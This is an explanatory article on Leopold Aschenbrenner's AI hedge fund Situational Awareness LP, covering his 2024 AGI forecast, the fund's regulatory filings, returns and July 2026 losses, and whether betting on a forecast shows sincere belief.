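# The Situational Awareness fund and the financial stakes of AI forecasters

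## The 2024 essays and the fund launched with them

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that bets on artificial intelligence transforming the economy within a few years. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, and they can borrow money and bet on prices falling. The fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published a series of essays, also titled *Situational Awareness*, forecasting that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts at most intellectual work, would arrive by about 2027. He announced the investment firm the same month. Press reports put the fund near $45 billion at its peak in mid-2026. It lost most of that in July 2026, and by November Aschenbrenner was exploring a rebuild that would again use borrowed money, according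 to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

Some people take a stake like this as evidence that a forecaster believes his own forecast, while others trust him less because he profits when investors come to share his view, and both can be right.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that he then joined the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund folded when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak"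 was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says the real cause was a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

### The forecast and its shopping list

*Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner's 165 pages of essays, bases its forecast mostly on extrapolation. He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the largest AI systems had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms added about as much again, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. He likened GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, its 2023 model, to a smart high-schooler, and projected that a second jump of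 that size would produce AGI around 2027. He argued that huge numbers of AGIs could then do AI research themselves, and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, would follow by the end of the decade. Much of the rest is about national security, including spies in the AI companies, a race with China, and an eventual government takeover of AGI development.

The most relevant chapter for an investor is *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, in which Aschenbrenner estimates the physical resources the trend would require. He starts from the cluster (the linked chips in a data centre) on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, which he estimates cost about $500 million to build and used 10 megawatts of power. He then assumes that the computing power of the largest clusters triples each year and that total spending on AI doubles each year.

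| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power it needs | World AI investment in the year | Power for AI, compared with total US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | about $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | about $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | about $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | about $8 trillion | 100% |

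He called these back-of-the-envelope numbers. He also argued that AI revenue could pay for all this. OpenAI's sales had been doubling about every six months, and on a naive projection one of the big technology companies would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. To make that figure seem more plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers buying an AI add-on at $100 a month, or about $140 billion a year. Share prices would then rise, and the first $10 trillion company might appear soon after.

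A forecast of enormous growth is no use to an investor if everyone else expects the same growth, because share prices already reflect it (the growth is "priced in"). Aschenbrenner's forecast in the chapter is an investment thesis because he also claimed that almost nobody had noticed the growth coming. US utilities had raised their forecast of growth in electricity generation over the next five years from 2.6% to 4.7%, and he wrote that they were "barely pricing in what's coming". TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expected its AI business to grow by 50% a year, a rate he described as glacial. In the introduction to the essays, he wrote that analysts covering Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, still thought 2024 might be near the peak.

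He also expected supply shortages, with power as the tightest constraint. In chips, he expected more trouble with high-speed memory and the "packaging" that joins memory to processor than with the processors themselves. Companies can usually charge more for scarce goods, so a reader who believed the table could largely work out which shares to buy. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to loosen its permitting and environmental rules and, if necessary, to run the new data centres on natural gas. These changes would have helped many of the same companies.

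### Announcing the firm

Aschenbrenner disclosed the firm on the "About" page of the essay site, where he wrote that he had "recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI" and named four anchor investors, the early backers whose commitments help to bring in others. He put the same notice on his personal site, above a link to the essays that he introduced with the sentence "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." Axios was already describing him as the founder of an AGI investment firm on 23 June, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

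The notice was on the author page, though, so someone who read the essays' introduction without clicking on the author's name would not have learned about his new firm. In the note that closes the introduction, he mentioned having worked at OpenAI and said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, but he did not mention the firm.

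The four backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who invest together in technology companies. Goldman writes that Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and that Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Friedman and Gross have since moved closer to the build-out that the essays describe. Fortune (March 2026) identified Friedman as head of AI products at Meta and Gross as co-leader of Meta Compute, the group in charge of the company's AI infrastructure.

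Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman as director of research. Shulman, then in his forties, was an AI forecaster and AI governance researcher with long-standing ties to the AI safety field. Aschenbrenner had thanked him in the essays for formative discussions. Shulman also had some finance experience from working at Clarium Capital, investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

### What he told Patel

The fullest early account of the plan is *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a podcast interview of more than four hours with Dwarkesh Patel, released alongside the essays. Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend, Aschenbrenner thanks Patel in the essays, and Fortune (July 2026) reports that they shared an office. Patel still asked the awkward question of why anyone who expects AGI within a few years would spend those years running an investment firm.

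Aschenbrenner gave two answers. The first was money and what it would be able to do. He expected the decade after AGI to be the wildest of all, and said that in that decade "capital will really matter". He also said that "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x", and that making the right bets in the right order would probably return far more. He offered no calculation for the hundredfold figure, so it is better read as an expression of enthusiasm than as an estimate.

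His second answer was independence. He said most of the people who saw AGI coming worked at AI companies and could not speak freely, but his own firm would let him speak in public and advise people in power. He wanted it to be "a brain trust on AI". Patel brought up a description of Thiel's hedge fund as a think tank inside a hedge fund, and Aschenbrenner said he would try to build that. He had just conceded that Thiel's fund "blew up" and that the case against his own was that it was too theoretical. Public influence was therefore part of the plan from the first month, alongside returns.

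Patel also asked about investors who had been right about the internet but lost their money by buying and selling at the wrong times. Aschenbrenner agreed that timing was critical. He said that for the past year the only real bet had been Nvidia, because AI was already a large part of its business. At TSMC, AI was only a few percent of sales, so even several doublings would hardly have shown. By mid-2024 the opportunities were widening to include TSMC, memory, packaging and power. Google would become interesting once its AI revenue was large enough to affect the whole company's results. Much later, explosive growth would push up interest rates and hurt shares, and it would be time for "the big bond short". Aschenbrenner said the firm had to survive being wrong on individual calls, such as a year in which AI stagnated, and he called not blowing up "task number one and two".

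Aschenbrenner thought the market had missed this because small groups of well-informed people can sometimes anticipate events before it does. As an economist, he used to believe that prices reflect what is known. He gave the example of people who took COVID seriously early in 2020 and bet on a crash. He acknowledged that he might be wrong. He also repeated a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI arrived, his intelligence would lose its market value but he would own capital, and if it did not, the firm would do badly but he would still be clever and in his twenties.

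### Shares instead of startups

There was some early confusion about what the firm would buy. On the Effective Altruism Forum a user named caruso quoted a report in The Information, a technology news site, that it would back startups. That would have been the usual route for someone with his contacts, but the bets he discussed with Patel were on listed shares and bonds. An investor in the fund, who runs a large hedge fund and spoke to Goldman anonymously, had asked him why he was not raising a venture capital fund, the kind that buys stakes in young private companies. Aschenbrenner replied, as the investor remembered it, that AGI would affect the world economy so broadly that only the most liquid markets, those where one can trade large sums quickly, would let him take full advantage of it. The answer fits the sequence he gave Patel, since a venture fund is a poor tool for betting against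 bonds. (The fund did later buy into private companies as well, among them the AI developer Anthropic.)

### When the fund began

Sources date the fund's start differently because they count different events. The legal entity, Situational Awareness LP, was formed on 6 May 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and about a month before the essays appeared. The public announcement came in June. Situational Awareness gives September 2024 as its founding date on its website. On 23 September, the main fund filed its first Form D, the notice with which a private fund tells the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it is raising money. The fund set a minimum investment of $5 million and had not yet sold anything to investors. The first sale came on 1 November 2024, which matches Hedgeweek's date of "late 2024".

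Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected Aschenbrenner of preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. The May registration date does not settle this, because registering a company takes very little time and he already knew at least two of the backers. The November date shows that the main fund had not yet taken investors' money when the essays came out in June 2024, so the essays could not have raised the price of shares it already held, though they could have helped it find investors.

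### How a hedge fund makes and loses money

A hedge fund's outside investors, called limited partners, supply money and leave the decisions to the manager. They traditionally pay a yearly fee of 2% of the money invested plus a performance fee of 20% of any profit. These are textbook rates, used here only for illustration. If a $10 million investment earns 30% in a year, the profit is $3 million, and the manager receives $200,000 plus $600,000. If the investment loses 30% instead, the investor loses $3 million, and the manager still collects the $200,000 but no performance fee. Unless managers have their own money in the fund, they share in the gains but not directly in the losses.

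Borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own capital and borrows $200 from its prime broker, the bank that lends to it and holds its positions. It uses the money to buy $300 of shares, so its leverage (total assets divided by its own capital) is 3. If the shares rise by 10%, the fund gains $30, or 30% of its capital. If they fall by 10%, the fund has $270 of shares and still owes $200, which leaves $70 of capital. Its leverage has risen to nearly 3.9, even though it has borrowed nothing more. A broker that allows leverage of no more than 3 then makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. The fund must either find $20 in cash to pay down the loan or sell $60 of shares, probably at a bad moment, and a large sale will push the price down further. A fall of one third from the starting price would wipe out the fund's capital.

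A long position means buying a share in the hope that its price rises. For a short position, the fund borrows a share, sells it at $100, and later has to buy one back to return it. If the price has dropped to $60, the fund keeps $40, less the cost of borrowing the share. If the price has risen to $250, the fund loses $150, and its potential loss has no upper limit. The "big bond short" would work the same way, profiting if interest rates rose, because higher rates lower the price of existing bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 3% a year and sells for $100 would be worth only about $57 if new bonds paid 10%.

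Options let a buyer bet with a limited loss. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a fund pays $5 for a call at $110. If the share rises to $150, the call is worth $40, and the fund has made a profit of seven times its outlay on a share that rose by half. If the share never gets past $110, the fund loses only the $5. Puts work the same way when prices fall. Options therefore appeal to investors who expect extreme events that others dismiss, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that he hoped to find "cheap insurance" of this sort against very high interest rates.

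Options also make a fund's positions hard to judge from outside. Large US managers must list their US-listed shares and options every quarter on Form 13F, which comes out up to 45 days after the quarter ends and omits short positions. Managers must report options at their notional value, which is the value of the shares they cover, rather than at what the fund paid. Goldman, for instance, mentions roughly $459 million in Intel call options in the fund's filing for the first quarter of 2025. That was the market price of the roughly 20 million Intel shares the options covered. The fund probably paid a small part of that sum for the options, but the form does not show the amount.

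## The fund's size, returns and reported holdings

Situational Awareness has filed eight of these quarterly forms. Many of the headlines about how fast the fund grew used the forms' totals, which do not measure the fund's size. The totals rose from $254.8 million at the end of 2024 to $20.24 billion in June 2026, then fell to $1.58 billion three months later.

The blogger kiankyars (2026) used the fund's regulatory filings to reconstruct its history through the end of 2025, and the data site Arkolith lists the same totals. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (Manuel, 2026) covers the March 2026 filing line by line. The last two totals come from *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026).

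| Holdings on | Made public | Total on Form 13F | Largest reported positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | February 2025 | $254.8 million | Marvell, Vistra, Vertiv |
| 31 March 2025 | May 2025 | $1.01 billion | Intel calls, Broadcom, Onto Innovation |
| 30 June 2025 | August 2025 | $2.12 billion | puts on a chip-share fund, Intel calls, Broadcom |
| 30 September 2025 | November 2025 | $4.14 billion | Intel calls, CoreWeave, Core Scientific |
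| 31 December 2025 | February 2026 | $5.52 billion | Bloom Energy, CoreWeave calls, Intel calls |
| 31 March 2026 | May 2026 | $13.68 billion | puts on a chip-share fund, Nvidia and Oracle |
| 30 June 2026 | August 2026 | $20.24 billion | SanDisk, Micron, Bloom Energy |
| 30 September 2026 | November 2026 | $1.58 billion | SharonAI, Bloom Energy calls, Nebius calls |

Data sites sometimes disagree by a day or a weekend about when a filing came out, because the SEC gives anything that arrives after 5:30 p.m. the next working day's date. The first filing, Situational Awareness' *Form 13F-HR* (2025), arrived at 5:58 p.m. on 11 February 2025 and carries the date of the 12th. The March 2026 filing arrived at 6:33 p.m. on a Friday, and investors speculated over the weekend about a document they could not see until Monday. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows that the fund's main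 legal vehicle also filed the March 2026 list under its own name, with an identical total, so adding the two together counts every position twice.

### How to read a Form 13F

A manager must file the form if it controls at least $100 million of the securities the form covers on the last trading day of any month in the year, according to *August 4 2026 SKRC Weekly* (2026), a list of compliance deadlines from the law firm Seward & Kissel. Those securities are mostly US-listed shares, exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) and listed options. Foreign companies count if their shares also trade in the United States, which is why TSMC appears in the fund's filings. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix does not appear, although the fund invested in it in late 2024 and profited.

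Besides short positions, the form leaves out private stakes, bonds, cash and most foreign shares. It also leaves out swaps, which are contracts with a bank that pass on the gain or loss on a share without the fund owning it. It does include listed options, which made up more than two thirds of the fund's reported total in March 2026. Some press accounts of the fund have wrongly said that the form omits all derivatives, which are contracts, such as options and swaps, whose value depends on the price of something else.

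In four consecutive filings, from March to December 2025, the fund reported calls on exactly 20,237,400 Intel shares. The calls' reported value is notional, so it rose from $459.6 million to $746.8 million over those nine months as Intel's share price rose from about $23 to about $37. The profit on the options could have been very different from that increase, depending on their cost, strike price and expiry date, none of which appear on the form.

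The headline total is most misleading in the March 2026 filing, where the $13.68 billion figure adds bets on falling prices to bets on rising ones. The total was 148% higher than three months earlier, and Manuel wrote that Aschenbrenner had more than doubled the size of his book, and attributed the increase to rising prices and new money. But the shares the fund owned outright were worth about $3.86 billion, slightly less than the $3.91 billion in December. Put options with a notional value of $8.46 billion made up 62% of the new total, and calls made up the other $1.36 billion.

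What the puts cost is anyone's guess. If the fund had paid 5% of their notional value, to take a purely illustrative rate, the whole set would have cost about $420 million, and that would also have been the most it could lose on them. (Manuel's table gives the fund 8,992,300 Nvidia put "contracts". That number is the count of underlying shares. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so the fund held 89,923 of them.)

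A 13F total can exceed the size of the fund because it counts options at notional value. In August 2025, TBPN Digest's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund is up 47% in H1, managing $1.5B* (2025) put the money under management at $1.5 billion, while the fund's filing for the end of June totaled $2.12 billion, including $1.02 billion in options. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the fund had roughly $5.5 billion in US equity exposure, but about $1.6 billion of that figure was options at notional value.

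Managers had until 14 August 2026 to report what they held on 30 June. By then Situational Awareness had sold nearly all of its listed holdings to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, in the July crisis. Readers who looked up the filing in August therefore saw mostly positions that the fund no longer held.

### From power stations to memory chips

The holdings in the first filing already resembled the essays' list of what AI would need. The filing covered six companies: Vistra, Talen and Constellation, which generate electricity; Vertiv and Modine, which make cooling equipment; and Marvell, which designs chips for data centres. It did not include Nvidia, although Aschenbrenner had told Patel that Nvidia had been the only real AI bet of the previous year.

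Early in 2025 the fund added the Intel calls, which made up nearly half of the reported total in March and were by far its largest position. By June it had also built up ordinary shareholdings of $328.5 million in Broadcom, which designs AI chips, and $246.9 million in Vistra. By September the fund had sold its Broadcom shares and held puts on the company instead, and by December it no longer held Vistra shares.

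The fund held Core Scientific for longer. The company began as a bitcoin miner, running warehouses of computers to earn cryptocurrency, and now rents space and power to AI firms. Many bitcoin miners own sites with large electricity connections, which AI developers find hard to get quickly. In August 2025 the fund disclosed a 5.8% stake, for which it had paid $213 million, and by mid-October it held 9.4%. The law requires an investor who passes 5% of a company to file a separate notice, Schedule 13D, and the notices for Core Scientific give a rare view of the fund's trading between quarter-ends. The fund sold 1.6 million shares the day after the first notice, then started buying again three weeks later and continued until 14 October.

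kiankyars reads the 2025 filings as a bet on bottlenecks, the power, sites, optical parts and storage without which nobody can run more AI chips. The purchases at the end of that year support this reading. Between September and December the fund more than tripled its holding in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity on site, to 10.1 million shares worth $875.5 million. Its shares and calls in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, came to $1.21 billion.

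In the first quarter of 2026 the fund sold about a third of its Bloom Energy shares and all of its holdings in Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical parts. It also dropped its Intel call options. It added to its holdings in bitcoin miners, increasing its CleanSpark stake more than sevenfold, and ended March with about $1.1 billion in seven current or former miners.

The chip puts got the attention, though. The analyst Josh Kale wrote on X that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". The largest put, at $2.04 billion, was on an exchange-traded fund of semiconductor stocks. Others were on Nvidia ($1.57 billion), Oracle ($1.07 billion), Broadcom ($1.01 billion), AMD ($969 million), Micron ($583 million) and TSMC ($535 million), with smaller amounts on ASML, Intel and Corning.

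The filing does not establish that the fund had turned against chips. The fund may have bought the puts to insure the rest of its portfolio, since a general fall in AI shares would have hurt the miners and CoreWeave along with Nvidia. It also owned chip shares that no 13F would list, including SK Hynix, so the puts may have offset holdings that outsiders could not see. The fund held calls on Micron and TSMC alongside the puts, a combination that pays off if prices move far in either direction.

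At the end of June, two memory companies made up 56% of the fund's reported total. Aschenbrenner reported 2.5 million shares of SanDisk, worth $5.7 billion, and 4.8 million shares of Micron, worth $5.6 billion. SanDisk makes flash storage, and Micron makes several kinds of memory, including the high-speed kind that the essays had expected to run short. The fund had roughly doubled its number of SanDisk shares since March, but most of the rise in that stake's value came from the share price, which went from about $635 to nearly $2,300. The filing also listed 2.6 million shares of TSMC, on which the fund had held far more puts than shares in March.

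After the sale to Citadel, the fund stayed out of listed shares until September. Its filing for the end of that month shows one large shareholding, $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) lists much smaller holdings in CleanSpark ($39 million), IREN ($21 million), Bitdeer ($20 million) and Fermi ($11 million). Most of the remaining $1 billion or so was the notional value of call options on Bloom Energy, Nebius, SanDisk and a fund of memory companies.

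Beren correctly calculates that the fund's reported holdings fell by 92%, but that figure does not measure how far its exposure to AI shares fell. Depending on their terms, the calls might have moved almost like $1 billion of shares or hardly at all. SharonAI lost 58% of its value in October, but the filing gives positions only on 30 September, so it does not show whether Aschenbrenner still held the shares when they fell.

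### Anthropic and the other private stakes

Anthropic, one of the fund's largest holdings for most of 2026, appeared on none of these forms. The fund took part in the February 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which draws on June 2026 reporting by the Wall Street Journal. By that June the stake was about 20% of the portfolio, or at least $4 billion. In November Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, put it at an estimated $5 billion.

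Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. That is 24 times the valuation at which the fund first bought. The fund's gain per share would be smaller, because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime and each old share represents a smaller part of the company.

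The total the fund paid is less clear. A $5 billion stake would be about 0.5% of a company worth $1 trillion, Anthropic's approximate valuation in July, or 0.36% of one worth $1.4 trillion, the target for the listing shortly before pricing. At the February 2025 valuation, the same fractions would have cost about $310 million or $220 million, and somewhat more after allowing for later share issues. Either purchase would have been very large for a fund that had reported $254.8 million of US shares a few weeks before. The fund probably bought part of the stake later at higher prices, in which case its average gain is well below the headline multiple.

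The owner of private shares may also be unable to sell them, whatever their valuation. Anthropic had the right to approve transfers of its shares, so when the fund needed cash in July, it could approach only firms that already held shares. Dina (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* that the fund offered these firms a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours to decide. Despite that headline, the fund kept its shares; Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that a deal for $3.5 billion of them fell apart.

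The fund's other private investments are smaller. It backed MatX, a startup that designs AI chips, and Fluidstack, a cloud-computing provider, alongside the trading firm Jane Street, which is also one of the fund's investors. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch reported that, after the July crisis, the fund put another $400 million into Source Foundry, a startup trying to make chip manufacturing faster and cheaper, bringing its total investment in the company to $500 million.

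Earlier in November, press reports described the fund's holdings as mostly private. After Anthropic's listing, Aschenbrenner told investors that about 70% of the portfolio was in publicly traded shares and 30% in private companies. This shift did not require any trades, because the listing moved the fund's Anthropic shares from the private category to the public one. If the fund still holds those shares at the end of December, they should appear on its next Form 13F, due in February 2027. Their inclusion would raise the reported total by several billion dollars even if the fund had bought no new shares.

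### Returns by period

Hedge funds do not publish their returns. The figures for Situational Awareness come from letters to investors and unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, so they deserve a little more caution than the filings. The fund's first audit period ran from November 2024 to December 2025, and no audit yet covers the 2026 results.

The fund lost money early in 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a fall in chip shares. It recovered to finish the first half of the year up 47% after fees, and the full year up roughly 200%. It gained about 270% in the first five months of 2026. By the end of June it was up 439% for the year, a figure that the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC credits to the Financial Times. The fund then lost 67% in July. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*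 (2026), it lost 65% after fees over the third quarter as a whole, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September.

A gain of 439% followed by a loss of 65% is consistent with an overall gain of 88.5%, because returns multiply. Each dollar in the fund on 1 January had become $5.39 by the end of June. A 65% loss then left 35% of that amount, or $1.89, which is a gain of about 89%. The difference from 88.5% is due to rounding. The Financial Times reported the June figure and the Wall Street Journal reported the September figures, so their close agreement is reassuring.

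The rest of the series holds together too. The table follows $100 invested at the start of 2025.

| Period | Reported return | Value of the $100 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| All of 2025 | about +200% | about $300 |
| January–May 2026 | about +270% | about $1,110 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | about $1,620 |
| July 2026 | −67% | about $530 |
| January–September 2026 | +88.5% | about $570 |

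By the end of May 2026 the $100 had grown about elevenfold, consistent with a June report that the fund had gained more than 1,000% since launch. June must have added about 46%, since the fund rose from 3.70 to 5.39 times its value at the start of the year. Roytburg reports that Aschenbrenner told investors on 30 July that the fund was still up 80% for the year. The calculation gives 5.39 × 0.33 = 1.78, a gain of 78%. August and September together then added around 5%.

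These percentages apply only to investors who were in the fund for the whole period, and many were not. A person who joined at the start of June 2026 was down about 49% by the end of September, and one who joined at the start of July was down 65%. The September figures also exclude the October fall in AI shares, when several of the fund's reported holdings lost at least a third of their value.

### How big the fund was

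Aschenbrenner's firm gives regulators two measures of size besides the 13F. Form D, the notice of fundraising, shows how much investors have put in since the fund opened. The main fund had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 by March 2026. The total excludes gains and losses and does not fall when investors withdraw money. The firm also files Form ADV, the yearly report of a registered investment adviser, where it reported $9.28 billion of "regulatory assets under management" in March 2026. That measure covers everything the funds own, including foreign shares and private stakes, without subtracting what they owe to lenders.

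| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $998 million (Form D) | September 2025 | money put in by investors since launch |
| $1.76 billion (Form D) | March 2026 | the same, after more fundraising |
| $9.28 billion (Form ADV) | filed March 2026 | all assets, including those bought with borrowed money |
| $13.68 billion (Form 13F) | 31 March 2026 | US-listed shares, plus the shares that options cover |
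| more than $20 billion (press) | early June 2026 | assets under management, probably without borrowed money |
| $20.24 billion (Form 13F) | 30 June 2026 | US-listed shares, plus the shares that options cover |
| $45 billion (press) | peak, mid-2026 | assets under management, on an unclear definition |
| about $10 billion (press) | after July 2026 | what was left, mostly private stakes |

The fund's 13F filing for December 2025 probably covered a smaller share of its assets than the roughly 59.5% that kiankyars calculates by comparing the filing's $5.52 billion total with the $9.28 billion. The total included $1.6 billion of options at notional value, which the fund's accounts would have carried at the much smaller price of the options themselves. The shares the fund owned outright came to only 42% of the $9.28 billion.

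The Wall Street Journal's sources estimated the whole fund's size in June 2026 at about $20 billion. The fund's US-listed positions were also worth about $20 billion at the end of that month, but the match is a coincidence.

The press figures for the fund's peak size are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times wrote that the fund had managed more than $20 billion before the crisis, while CNBC reported a peak of $45 billion. The reported returns suggest that the lower figure was right for late May but out of date by the time the crisis came. If the fund had about $20 billion of its own capital at the end of May, a 46% gain in June would have raised that to about $29 billion, and a 67% loss in July would have left about $9.6 billion, very close to the $10 billion that reporters say remained. New money would change these sums somewhat.

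The $45 billion figure does not fit so well. Roytburg calls it capital, which would mean that it excludes loans. But a fund that lost 67% of $45 billion would have about $15 billion left. Dina's estimate that the fund lost roughly $30 billion in July has the same problem. The $45 billion may have been a brief high in July, before the fall began, although this would require a gain of around 50% in a few weeks on top of June's. Or it may include some borrowed money.

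Borrowing does not reconcile the figures either, because the reported leverage is so high. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the fund was leveraged three to four times, but also that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make total assets four to five times capital. Even leverage of three on $29 billion would mean assets of nearly $90 billion, about twice the $45 billion figure and more than four times the 13F total for June. Either the fund held a very large amount through foreign shares and swaps, or the leverage applied to only part of the portfolio. The best estimate of investors' capital in the fund at the end of June is about $30 billion, but their total exposure to AI shares at that point is unknown.

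## The case that investing shows sincere belief

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who once shared a home with Aschenbrenner, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change", a phrase charities and campaigners use for an account of how an action will bring about the result they want. Douglas said Aschenbrenner runs the fund partly so that people in finance will listen to him, and paraphrased the message as "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is." A spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund.

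Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, put his own money into the fund and later became an adviser to it, so he is not a neutral source. He told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman reminded him of the few investors who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages, and said, "If you want to have variant perception, it helps to be a little variant." (A variant perception is a view that differs from the market's.) His best evidence is from January 2025, when DeepSeek's new model set off the fall in chip shares. Duncan says the two men had already been following DeepSeek, judged the fall an overreaction, and bought while others sold. An analyst reportedly used the words "Leopold says it's fine" to persuade a large technology fund to keep its shares.

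This episode is stronger evidence of Aschenbrenner's sincerity than the launch of the fund. Many people will start a fund based on a fashionable idea, but those who privately doubt the idea will find it harder to buy more just after it has lost them money.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economic theory behind the defence starts from the weakness of words. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. An adviser knows some fact and a listener acts on his report, but the adviser wants a somewhat different action from the one that would be best for the listener. In their standard example the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser always wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the most he can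 credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, he can convey nothing at all, because the listener knows he would exaggerate. A bare forecast of AGI by 2027, from someone who profits when others agree, has this problem. (The essays are better than cheap talk to the extent that readers can check their arguments.)

Michael Spence had described a way around the problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose an able worker produces $2 of value and a less able one $1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less able worker $1 in effort and the able worker 50 cents. If employers pay $2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and $1 to everyone else, the able worker spends 75 cents to earn an extra dollar. The less able worker would have to spend $1.50, so he doesn't bother. The diploma identifies the able worker even if education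 teaches nothing useful. It works as a signal because it costs the able worker less, so an expense that was the same for everyone would not help employers tell workers apart.

A bet can work in the same way. Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for a price q, so that q is roughly the probability the market gives the event. A stake of s buys s/q contracts. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to collect ps/q, and his expected profit is

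ps/q − s = s(p − q)/q.

If a contract that pays $1 has a price of 20 cents, a $100 stake buys 500 contracts. A believer who thinks the probability is 50% expects to collect $250 and gain $150. A pretender who says 50% but privately thinks 10% expects to collect $50 and lose $50. The pretender will stay out unless the attention he gets from betting is worth more than $50 to him. If the attention is worth $5,000, the stake must be above $10,000 to keep him out.

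The formula also shows a limit to this argument that the fund's defenders tend to overlook. A third person says 50% but privately thinks 30%. He still expects to gain $50, so he bets, and an observer can't distinguish him from the believer. Placing the bet shows that a person thinks the event is likelier than the market does, or that he values the attention, but not that he believes the number he announced.

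Situational Awareness's Form 13F filings, which the investment firm Syz Group called "the proof of conviction" in June 2026, are decent evidence of conviction about AI infrastructure but much weaker evidence of conviction about AGI. An investor who expected only a few more years of heavy spending on data centres would have bought much the same power, memory and chip shares as one who expected AGI by 2027.

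Attention is worth far more to a fund manager than to a pundit, because it brings in investors who pay him fees. Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount*, wrote that "belief itself has become a form of capital". If so, a display of conviction can pay for itself, and a stake has to be large to be good evidence of sincere belief. According to Roytburg's article, the fund "nearly blew up" in the July 2026 crisis, so the bet at least carried a risk of serious loss.

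### The tradition of betting on forecasts

Several economists at George Mason University have argued for years that commentators should bet on what they say. One of them, Alex Tabarrok, defended the practice in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the favourite for re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered a critic a bet, and Margaret Sullivan of the New York Times thought the offer damaged his credibility. Tabarrok thought the offer strengthened his credibility, because a bet "costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter", which is Spence's condition.

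Tabarrok's argument depends on how the bet is set up. Silver should have been willing to take either side at his own odds, so the bet did not require him to want Obama to win. Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary, choose the side at random, and not tell him which side it had chosen until after the election. He thought this would make Silver indifferent to the result and keen to be accurate.

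The random choice achieves the first aim. It does less for the second, because a wrong number would earn Silver as much on one side as it would cost him on the other. Letting the critic choose the side would fix that, since the critic would pick whichever side the error favoured.

A hedge fund has neither feature. Aschenbrenner picked his own side, at market prices, and he gains if AI shares rise. Tabarrok's case for betting supports the view that the fund shows belief, but not that it makes him disinterested.

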